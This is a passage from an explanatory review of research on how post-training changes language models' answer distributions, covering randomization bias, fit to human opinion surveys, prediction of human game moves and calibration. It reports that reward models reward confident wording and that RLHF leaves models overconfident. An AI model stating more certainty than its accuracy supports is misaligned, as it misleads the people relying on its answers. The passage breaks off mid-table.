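The proportions matter when someone combines many replies. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions in separate calls and to place the correct answer at random. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B put it in position C 55% of the time and in position A less than 5%, so a student could do well by always guessing C. Gu and colleagues told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server D 0.1%, so an attacker who noticed this could target D and succeed 99.9% of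 the time, compared with 75% if the choice were random. The prompt explained why the proportions mattered, so it is less likely that the model misunderstood what the user wanted.

People are poor randomizers too, so a uniform distribution may be the wrong target. West and Potts cite psychological studies in which people favoured 7 and avoided repeating numbers. The post-trained models do the same, but to imitate people well they would also have to match the frequencies of people's answers. It would be surprising if 97% of people asked for a number from 1 to 10 said 7. West and Potts compared the models' numbers with a computer's random numbers, and Jang and colleagues compared theirs with a uniform distribution, so neither comparison measures how closely the models match people.

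## Do post-trained models match human opinions and choices worse?

On survey questions, post-trained models usually match the public's answers worse than their base models do, often by a wide margin. Base models are also better at predicting what people do in long games, where each move depends on earlier ones, but post-trained models are better at predicting single decisions.

### The first large comparison with opinion polls

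*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to privacy. Pew publishes each respondent's answers and demographic details, so the researchers could calculate the share of people who chose each answer, both overall and within 60 demographic groups.

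Each model received a question with lettered options and had to answer with a letter. The researchers read the model's probability for each letter, excluded the option of refusing to answer, and rescaled the others to add up to 1. If a model gave "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, and the rest went to tokens that weren't options, they treated its distribution as 75% A and 25% B.

Most survey answers have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". TV distance doesn't depend on this order. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always picks "a fair amount" and a model that always picks "not at all" both have a TV distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest amount of movement that turns one distribution into the other. Moving an answer by three steps counts three times as much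 as moving it by one. They divided the distance by its maximum and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1.

The table shows how well three OpenAI models matched Americans of different political views.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (supervised) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
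| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

On a question with four options, a score of 0.79 means answers would have to move by an average of about 0.6 of a step to match the group's, and a score of 0.70 means about 0.9 of a step.

Text-davinci-003 matched every group worse than davinci did, including liberals. The match worsened about twice as much for very conservative people (0.111) as for liberals (0.053), which left liberals as the best-matched group. These results are often summarized as human feedback making the models more liberal, which is true only in a relative sense. The best-matched income group also changed, from people earning under $30,000 for davinci to those earning over $100,000 for text-davinci-003.

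Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the newer OpenAI models best matched the opinions of groups similar to the labelers described in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They didn't conclude that the labelers' opinions had influenced the models, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated outputs for its API models.

The drop from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 was larger than the drop from davinci to text-davinci-002 for every group. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 is also the closest the study comes to testing RLHF, because they share a base model, which wasn't davinci.

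Two other results make the effect of post-training harder to judge. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, outscored davinci for all five political groups. This may be because a weak model spreads its probability over the options, which is a fairly good guess when people disagree. Ada is unlikely to have learned more about American opinion than davinci. AI21's post-trained model also scored almost the same as its base model of similar size (0.804 and 0.810 for moderates), but this may be weak evidence because the researchers weren't sure that the supposed base model had received no instruction tuning.

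When told to answer as a member of a particular group, such as Democrats, most models matched that group somewhat better. The improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups they had matched badly remained the worst matched.

### Later comparisons with the matching base model

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, whose post-training includes RLHF. Each prompt named one of 22 American groups and had the model answer as a member of it. The models answered a set of contentious Pew questions and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, another long-running survey of Americans. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, where lower is better.

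| Source of the predicted distribution | Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Resample of the human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, post-trained | 0.308 | 0.383 |

Post-training nearly doubled the distance on both surveys, but the base model did hardly any better than an equal split. In this pair, then, post-training replaced almost even predictions with confident, inaccurate ones, rather than destroying a good model of public opinion. According to Suh and colleagues, the chat model gave most of its probability to one particular token, such as "A". A preference for a letter, rather than an opinion, would produce a large error whatever the model had learned about the public.

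Changing the group in the prompt also had little sensible effect on the base model's answers. People tend to disagree more the further apart their levels of education are, but the base model's answers for different education groups didn't follow this pattern.

Larger base models did better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a distance of 0.138 on the Pew questions, about a quarter of the way from an equal split to a resample of real people. But this depended on the prompt. When the same model was told to answer "as if" it belonged to the group, instead of being given the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, its distance rose to 0.209, worse than an equal split.

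Sorensen and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing base and post-trained versions of three model families on seven datasets. Five of the datasets contain people's opinions, ratings or self-descriptions. The other two are the Number Game, in which people judge whether a number fits a hidden rule, and artificial problems about draws from an urn. Each prompt contained a task description and one question, without examples. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers and measured their JS divergence from the target. Each cell shows the base model's divergence followed by the post-trained model's.

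| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality inventory | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
| Interest in books | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Habermas (opinions) | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
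| Number Game | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |
| Urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

GlobalOpinionQA contains survey questions from many countries. On these questions, post-training roughly tripled the divergence for Gemma and Qwen and raised it by half for Llama.

The paper states that post-trained models did worse on all tasks, but in its table the post-trained Llama was closer to the target than its base model on the urn problems. The same model was also the exception in Jang and colleagues' test, where it followed a stated 70/30 split better than its base model did. Both tasks involve random draws, so these exceptions don't weaken the finding that post-training made the match to human opinions worse in every model family.

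Averaged over the seven datasets, post-training raised the divergence to 3.2 times its original value for Gemma, 3.6 times for Qwen and 1.7 times for Llama. The details of each developer's method probably matter, since the increase varied so much between models. All three comparisons cover the whole of post-training, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase comes from RLHF.

Rescaling the probabilities favours the base models in one respect, because it leaves out invalid answers. Only about half of the base models' probability went to valid answers, compared with more than 90% for the post-trained models. Anyone sampling from a base model with the same prompt would have to discard about half of the replies to get the distribution in the table.

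The benchmark by Meister and colleagues is often cited in this debate, but its main comparison includes only post-trained models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. In the same benchmark, crowd workers who estimated how a group had answered were off by an average TV distance of 0.250, while GPT-4 was off by 0.204 when it stated percentages. A post-trained model can evidently describe public opinion about as well as an ordinary person.

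### Too little spread, or the wrong centre

A model's distribution of opinions can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. It can have too little spread, leaving out less common views, or its centre can be in the wrong place, making the population seem more liberal, more religious or fonder of books than it is.

Suppose the public splits evenly over a proposal, and two models try to reproduce its answers.

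| Answer | Public | Narrow model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Agree | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Disagree | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Strongly disagree | 20% | 0% | 10% |

The narrow model correctly puts support for the proposal at half the public, but none of its simulated people feel strongly about it. The shifted model produces about the right variety of opinions but puts support at 70%. The narrow model is therefore more useful to a campaign that wants to know whether it will win, and the shifted model is more useful to a sociologist studying polarization.

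Which model is better depends on the measure used. The narrow model is further from the public in TV distance (0.40 against 0.20), while the shifted model is further in Wasserstein distance (0.50 steps against 0.40). Neither score alone is enough to tell whether a model's distribution is too narrow or shifted. Raising the temperature can widen an overly narrow distribution, but it can't move the centre to the other side of the scale.

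Text-davinci-003 had both problems. On most OpinionQA questions, it gave one option a probability above 0.99, even where people disagree strongly. To find out whose view that option represented, Santurkar and colleagues moved nearly all the weight in each political group's real answers onto the group's most common answer, then compared the model with these exaggerated versions. The model's answers were close to those of the exaggerated liberals and moderates. For instance, it gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates Democratic opinion. Comparing only the top answers would have made it look like an excellent model of Democrats.

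GPT-4's error seems to have been mostly in how widely it spread probability across the answers. In Meister and colleagues' benchmark, adjusting the temperature reduced the TV distance of its answer probabilities from 0.550 to 0.273, nearly as low as for the percentages it stated. The same method reduced the post-trained Llama 3 70B's distance only from 0.495 to 0.469. This doesn't show whether Llama centred its probability on the wrong answers, because the adjusted temperature can't have been the best one for these questions. A high enough temperature makes any model split its probability equally among the answers, which would have reduced the distance to 0.363.

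A clearer case of a shifted centre comes from Meister and colleagues, who showed people summaries of 235 well-known books and asked how likely they were to read each one. They also had five post-trained models imitate Democrats. The simulated Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real ones, and "very likely" to read it 25% of the time, compared with 12%. The models used the whole scale rather than collapsing onto one answer, but they exaggerated how much Democrats want to read, which looks like a stereotype. When the prompt included a group's real answers about five similar books, most of the error disappeared. Because the test didn't include base models, we can't tell whether post-training created the stereotype or the models learned it from ordinary text.

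### When one answer per person is enough

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still be a good model of a population. Researchers who simulate a survey often write a separate description for each imaginary respondent and collect one answer from each, so differences between the descriptions can produce variety in the answers.

A model might be given descriptions of 1,000 people, each detailed enough to determine that person's answer. If 700 would say "yes" and 300 would say "no", the model can reproduce the 70/30 split exactly without any randomness. Adding randomness to its answers would make the simulation worse.

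The method fails when people with the same description disagree. Suppose each description gives only the person's party, the population is split evenly between two parties, and 80% of one party and 60% of the other answer "yes". Then 70% of the whole population answers "yes", but a model that always gives each party's most common answer produces "yes" 100% of the time.

With different numbers, the same mistake can be hard to see in the total. If support is 80% in one party and 40% in the other, the population splits 60/40 and the model produces 50/50. The total is only ten points off, even though the model shows no dissent within either party. A simulated survey can therefore match a national result fairly well and still be useless for studying the groups within it.

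Whether one answer is enough may depend on how much the model knows about the person. Jang and colleagues' simulated respondents, with six demographic facts each, were too alike. Sorensen and colleagues gave models much more information. In one of their tests, the prompt contained up to 21 of a real person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and the model had to predict that person's next answer.

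| Model | Correct answers, base → post-trained | Average loss, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 |

Even with this information, the models' best guesses were wrong more than half the time, so a realistic simulation still has to spread probability over several answers. Post-training hardly changed how often the best guess was right, but the loss on the person's real answer rose steeply for Gemma and Qwen. If the loss uses natural logarithms, Gemma's typical probability for that answer fell from 22% to below 2%. The post-trained model put almost all of its probability on its best guess.

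Across all the paper's tasks with a fixed set of answers, many of which involve predicting a particular person's responses, post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. On eight ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and ability in the same format, post-training usually left accuracy unchanged or raised it. So post-trained models can still learn from examples in the prompt, but they seem to have particular trouble when the examples should override what they would otherwise predict.

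### Predicting people's moves in long games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether models can predict the choices people make when money or points are at stake, rather than the opinions they report. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions by human players.

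The decisions came from four kinds of game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value every round, and the human accepts or rejects each offer. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends products of varying quality for 20 rounds, and the human decides each time whether to buy. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange prices, and the human can accept, reject or trade with somebody else. The fourth kind consists of two classic games that people played for ten rounds each. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

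The models predicted human players' decisions rather than playing themselves. For each decision, a model received the rules, the player's role and everything that had happened so far, followed by the beginning of a structured record with an empty field for the decision. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible entries, such as "accept" and "reject", and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then correlated each model's probability of "accept" with what the players did, counting an acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0. The model with the higher correlation in each pair won the comparison.

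Base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. The base models won most of the comparisons in each kind of game, and their lead tended to grow with model size. In the bargaining game, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

Each pair could have entered four comparisons, for a total of 480, but only 235 counted. The researchers left out a pair when either model gave less than 80% of its probability to valid decisions, or when neither reached a correlation of 0.3. Without these filters, base models won 380 to 100. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the filters, but base models won most comparisons in every game under every combination of thresholds.

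The reported odds against such a result arising by chance, more than 10^40 to 1, overstate the certainty because the 235 comparisons aren't independent. Many of the pairs are closely related, including 32 from the Qwen family alone, and all of them made predictions about the same human decisions. Base models also won the majority of comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, which is more persuasive.

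Prompt format seems to account for part of the base models' original lead, but not most of it. In the original comparison, the base models received plain text and the post-trained models received the chat format. Base models still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on.

The researchers also tested whether the post-trained models did worse because they were answering for themselves instead of predicting the player. In the bargaining and negotiation games, the researchers told the models to predict what a participant had decided. Base models still predicted better in 105 comparisons and worse in 3. Asking the models to play a selfish, emotional or inexperienced player didn't improve the post-trained models' predictions either.

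In the bargaining game, the acceptance probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had a correlation of 0.39 with people's decisions. The post-trained version's correlation was −0.27, meaning it tended to give a higher probability of acceptance to the offers that people rejected. Sharpening alone would have left the ranking of the offers unchanged, so post-training must have changed which offers the model treated as acceptable.

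### Single decisions reverse the result

The same researchers found the opposite pattern in one-shot games, where players have no history to follow. They used 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options, with about 93,000 human decisions in total. Post-trained models matched human choices better in 57 comparisons and base models in 14, a ratio of 4.1 to 1. The games fall into 12 types by payoff pattern, and post-trained models did better in most comparisons for every type. One type is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where base models had done better when people played ten rounds.

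They also tested 1,001 problems with no opponent, each a choice between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) or an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). Post-trained models won 62 to 28.

The reversal appears even within the long games. The table separates the first round from later rounds and lists the base models' wins first.

| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32–61 | 82–4 |
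| Negotiation | 33–39 | 56–1 |
| Persuasion | 23–30 | 31–8 |

(The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes don't appear because every player starts them in the same situation, which leaves nothing to correlate.)

In bargaining, the post-trained models have a clear lead in round one. In the other two games their lead is so small that it could easily be due to chance, so the two kinds of model are probably about equal there until a history develops. But the change between the first round and the rest is large in all three games, and it is the best evidence that history matters. The first and later rounds of a bargaining game share the same rules and setting, whereas the one-shot games and the lotteries differ from the long games in many ways, including their participants, their subject matter and how often such problems appear in textbooks.

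### What a correlation leaves out

Correlation measures only whether a model's probability of acceptance rises and falls with people's behaviour, so none of these results shows that a model's probabilities match the frequencies of people's choices.

Suppose people accept three offers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, and two models predict the rates.

| Offer | People who accept | Model X | Model Y |
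|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 49% | 30% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Third | 80% | 51% | 80% |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Average error | | 19 points | 7 points |

Model X has a perfect correlation, although its probability for every offer is close to 50%. Model Y does better on any measure of distance but would rank below Model X in Shapira and colleagues' comparison.

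Base models could therefore win 213 comparisons without reproducing how often people accept, and post-trained models could win the comparisons on one-shot games while giving far too much probability to the more popular choice. The results show how well the models tell likely choices from unlikely ones, but not much about whether sampled choices would match human rates. A simulation of a thousand bargainers using the winning base models might still get the overall rate of agreement badly wrong.

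The correlations were also modest, with no base or post-trained model reaching 0.5 in bargaining, persuasion or negotiation. The best base models therefore left much of people's behaviour unexplained. Some of this is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of a population can't predict each person's decision. If every offer had a 70% chance of being accepted, for example, no predictions could correlate with people's choices.

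The two sets of tests also measured correlation against different targets. In the long games, each situation arose only once, so the target was a single person's decision. In the one-shot games and lotteries, many people faced the same problem, so the target was the share who chose each option. This difference could in principle explain part of the reversal, but the bargaining results suggest that it isn't the main cause, because they use single decisions in every round.

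### Do post-trained models predict what people ought to do?

Shapira and colleagues explain both halves of their result by a *normative bias*, meaning that preference training moves a model towards how people think they should act rather than how they do act. The bias arises because raters reward replies that are fair, cooperative and socially appropriate. In a long game, however, people bluff, bear grudges and punish opponents who cheated them earlier, so the model predicts them badly. In a single decision, people have nobody to punish and no reputation to protect, so they stay closer to the norm and the bias does little harm to the model's predictions.

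To test this, the researchers calculated the *Nash equilibrium* of each one-shot game, a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. It is the standard textbook prediction for players who rationally pursue their own interests. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The average correlation was 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. So post-training moved the models' predictions towards the equilibrium, which is a decent guide to how people play these games.

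This is good evidence for half of the account, but "normative" can mean either equilibrium play or behaviour that people approve of. The two conflict in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other but raters are supposed to reward fairness and cooperation. The equilibrium results suggest that post-trained models have become better at solving textbook problems, perhaps because post-training includes so many questions with correct answers. They don't show that the models now predict what people approve of.

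Other explanations fit some of the same facts:

- **Forgetting.** Post-training may have damaged the models' general abilities. Shapira and colleagues reject this because the post-trained models would then have lost everywhere, and they won on single decisions. That rules out a uniform loss but not the loss of one particular skill.
- **Familiarity.** One-shot games are standard examples in economics courses, and models have probably seen many discussions of them. The researchers accept that post-training may strengthen textbook answers to familiar problems, whereas each long game develops in its own way.
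- **Understanding the question.** Post-trained models are better at following instructions. A lottery problem takes some working out, and a base model may do worse on it simply because it reads the problem less well.
- **Narrowing.** RLHF concentrates probability on highly rated answers, and the unusual reactions that matter in long games may be among those it suppresses. The researchers regard this as the mechanism behind the normative bias. It can't be the whole story, given that some correlations changed sign.
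- **Weaker use of history.** Post-trained models may be worse at changing their expectations in response to what has happened earlier in the prompt.

The last of these is perhaps the most serious rival explanation, because it predicts the change after round one without referring to norms. It also has independent support from Sorensen and colleagues, who found that post-trained models often do worse when they must adapt to a particular person's earlier answers. A model that makes the same confident prediction every round will do well at the start and fall behind once the players begin reacting to each other, whether or not people would endorse the behavior it predicts.

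If post-trained models have a normative bias, they should predict long games well when people remain fair and cooperative, and badly only when people retaliate or deceive. If they instead make weaker use of history, they should have trouble with both. Testing these two kinds of long games separately would distinguish the explanations more directly than comparing long games with lotteries. Comparing checkpoints from successive stages of post-training would be just as useful, because the normative bias is supposed to come from raters' preferences, but the 120 pairs measure the combined effect of everything developers did after pretraining.

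## Are a post-trained model's probabilities less well calibrated?

On factual questions, a base model's probabilities usually match how often it is right fairly well, while post-trained models tend to be overconfident. Rescaling the probabilities often removes much of this error. At least one model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was better calibrated after post-training than before it on most of the tasks in one comparison.

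On a factual question, unlike a survey question, greater certainty is an error only if the model's accuracy doesn't rise to match. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of 100 questions about capital cities and gets 70 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. Training then raises all these probabilities to 99%. If the model has also learned more capitals and now gets 99 right, it is still calibrated and more useful. If its answers haven't changed, its confidence is 29 points too high.

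### GPT-4 before and after post-training

The best-known evidence is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. It took the model's probability for each of the four options, sorted these probabilities into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007, and the post-trained model's was 0.074.

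The second graph is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used for RLHF. But the comparison covers post-training as a whole, because OpenAI didn't include a graph for an intermediate model with only supervised fine-tuning.

GPT-4's error of 0.074 is an average over all four options, so its overconfidence in the option it chooses can be larger. Suppose a model always gives one option 100% and the other three 0%, and is wrong on 15% of questions. Its chosen options are 15 points overconfident, and its rejected options are each 5 points underconfident because they are right 5% of the time. The average gap is 7.5 points, which is about the same as GPT-4's error, though less extreme patterns could produce the same number.

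Some researchers consider the loss of calibration an acceptable tradeoff. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model trained to predict accurately will sometimes state falsehoods, and that post-training makes it do so less often but also makes it less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it isn't calibrated in their sense, because its outputs don't follow the distribution of text. This argument doesn't justify the GPT-4 result very well, because the model has to choose a letter on a multiple-choice test, and giving 99% to a wrong one doesn't avoid any falsehoods.

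### What one change of temperature repaired

Researchers at Anthropic had already seen the same problem. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) mainly studied base models and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made their calibration much worse, so even a base model's good calibration depends on the format.

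In a quick experiment, they also tested models they had trained with RLHF from the same base models. These models' probabilities appeared very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

A temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds between any two options by 2.5. If this restores calibration, training must have made the log-odds about 2.5 times too large. With two options, the model would have given a probability of 89% to answers that are correct 70% of the time, and 99.6% to answers that are correct 90% of the time.

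Changing the temperature doesn't reorder the options, so it can only restore calibration if answers with higher probabilities were already right more often than those with lower ones. The repair therefore implies that RLHF distorted the scale of the probabilities but preserved their order. The typicality-bias formula describes this kind of distortion, since it raises the reference model's probabilities to a power, but other causes could have the same effect. Because calibration averages over many questions, RLHF could still have changed the base model's ranking on some of them.

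Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that a temperature couldn't fix. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives this some support. It found that the distortion after RLHF varies, and predicting a separate temperature for each token improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. A single temperature can still remove most of the calibration error. In one set of results in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), fitting a temperature to questions with known answers cut the ECE from 21.8% to 4.1%.

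Temperature scaling can't change a probability of exactly 1, though. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a confidence of exactly 1 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. The paper's correction, fitted after training, brought GPT-4o's ECE to 4.8% or less on every benchmark. But any correction that uses only the probability must give all the answers at 1 the same new confidence. If 10% of those answers are wrong, it can lower their confidence to 0.9, but it can't identify the wrong ones.

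### Confidence stated in words

We can ask a model how sure it is instead of reading its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on five post-trained models and three question sets: trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Many of the models didn't expose their token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and estimated the model's probability from the share that agreed with the most common answer. They also asked each model to state a probability along with its answer, or to give four possible answers with a probability for each.

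Each cell shows the ECE of the sampled confidence, then of the confidence stated with one answer, then with four.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
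| Llama 2 70B, post-trained | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's probabilities in nearly every case, and listing four answers often helped a lot, though Claude 1, an older model, benefited less. This resembles GPT-4o's ability to describe a 70/30 split it couldn't sample from, since "I'm 70% sure" can be the best single reply to a question.

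Fitting a temperature to the sampled confidence helped much less than it had for Kadavath and colleagues, reducing GPT-4's error on SciQ only from 0.219 to 0.165. One likely reason is that when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 100%, which no temperature can lower.

Better calibration didn't always make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Llama 2, sampled confidence was too high overall, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence stated with one answer did, scoring 0.865 against 0.793 on TriviaQA and 0.707 against 0.648 on SciQ (higher is better).

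Tian and colleagues also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 70B and found that post-training generally made the model's probabilities less well calibrated. They didn't ask the base model to state its confidence, so the table doesn't show how post-training affected the calibration of stated confidence.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) provides evidence about RLHF alone, because it tested two supervised fine-tuned models before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the models' stated confidence was too high by a larger margin. The paper traces this to the reward models, which gave higher scores to responses that expressed high confidence, whether or not they were good.

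Hedges such as "I think" also affect the scores that reward models give. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot. Its average score was 4.0 for plain statements, 0.8 for statements with an expression of certainty, and −1.9 for statements with an expression of doubt. Training a language model with it would therefore strongly discourage hedging, although the most confident wording didn't score highest. Even at the maximum temperature, language models still produced more expressions of certainty than of doubt. Correcting a model's probabilities may therefore leave its wording as overconfident as before.

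### Why pretraining calibrates whole answers

Pretraining teaches a model to predict tokens, so it isn't obvious why its confidence in the *meaning* of an answer should be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why by considering what would happen if it weren't.

Suppose that on questions where 70% of a base model's sampled responses agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by an average of about 0.023 nats per question if it reduced the probability of every wording of that answer until those probabilities added up to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is plausible, but they have only partial proofs for it.

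The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can work out, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give a particular answer. To lower the total probability of "Paris" and "It's Paris", it has to change the probabilities of their different first tokens. The model can do this for a question about a capital, but in a long calculation it often can't predict its final answer until it has done the working.

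The theory therefore predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer immediately, and that written reasoning can make them less calibrated. The theory also applies to supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same loss as pretraining. It gives no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but doesn't rule it out.

Nakkiran and colleagues found that nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of math problems and two of factual questions. They gave every model five worked examples and sampled 50 responses per question.

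The comparison that best isolates preference training used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a supervised fine-tuned version, and that fine-tuned version after DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is only one model lineage, but it suggests that the preference stage causes the miscalibration, which fits the theory.

Written reasoning often had the opposite effect. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned first were *underconfident*. For example, if 30 of 50 responses reached the right answer and the other 20 were spread over different wrong ones, the most common answer would be right, but the model's confidence would be only 60%. A model that did this on every problem would have 100% accuracy and a large calibration error. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on the easier mathematics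 set and overconfident on the harder one.

### Newer models and other kinds of training

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (September 2026) claims that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves, and still cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 result as support. It also cites new evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when a user supplies it. A model's probability for an answer therefore depends on who seems to have given it, even though that has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

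Calibration can also depend on how a question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) asked the base and RLHF-trained versions of Llama 2 the same questions in different words. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings, and combining several wordings helped little. The post-trained model's answers varied more with the wording, so it can assign too high a probability to its answer for each wording even when those answers differ.

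Results on reinforcement learning with modern reasoning models are mixed. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared different types of further training on Qwen3 models whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Average ECE fell to 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning, but only slightly, to 0.135, after more reinforcement learning, and DPO gave a similar pattern. The paper attributes the slight improvement from reinforcement learning to the models getting more answers right, which made their equally high confidence less excessive.

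Any model's calibration error can fall because the model becomes more accurate. If a model is certain of every answer, its calibration error equals its error rate, so learning more facts lowers that error even if the model remains certain of everything. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares two models on medical exam questions. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at a similar confidence. A strong model's low calibration error may therefore reflect how much it knows more than how well it recognizes when it could be wrong.

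*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that a reasoning model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning was better calibrated on TriviaQA than its base model (an ECE of 0.120 versus 0.146). A different model, trained with reinforcement learning alone, had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its starting model's. The paper concludes that combining the two stages improves calibration and that using either alone worsens it. But the pipelines were used on different models, so something other than the choice of stages may explain the difference.

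### The exception of Llama 3.1

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) calls poor calibration after preference training a "universal issue". Sorensen and colleagues' results contradict this. They measured the ECE of three pairs of models on five multiple-choice tasks. Most of the tasks involved predicting a particular person's answers from their earlier answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched the answer that person had given.

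| Task | Gemma 3 12B, base → post-trained | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
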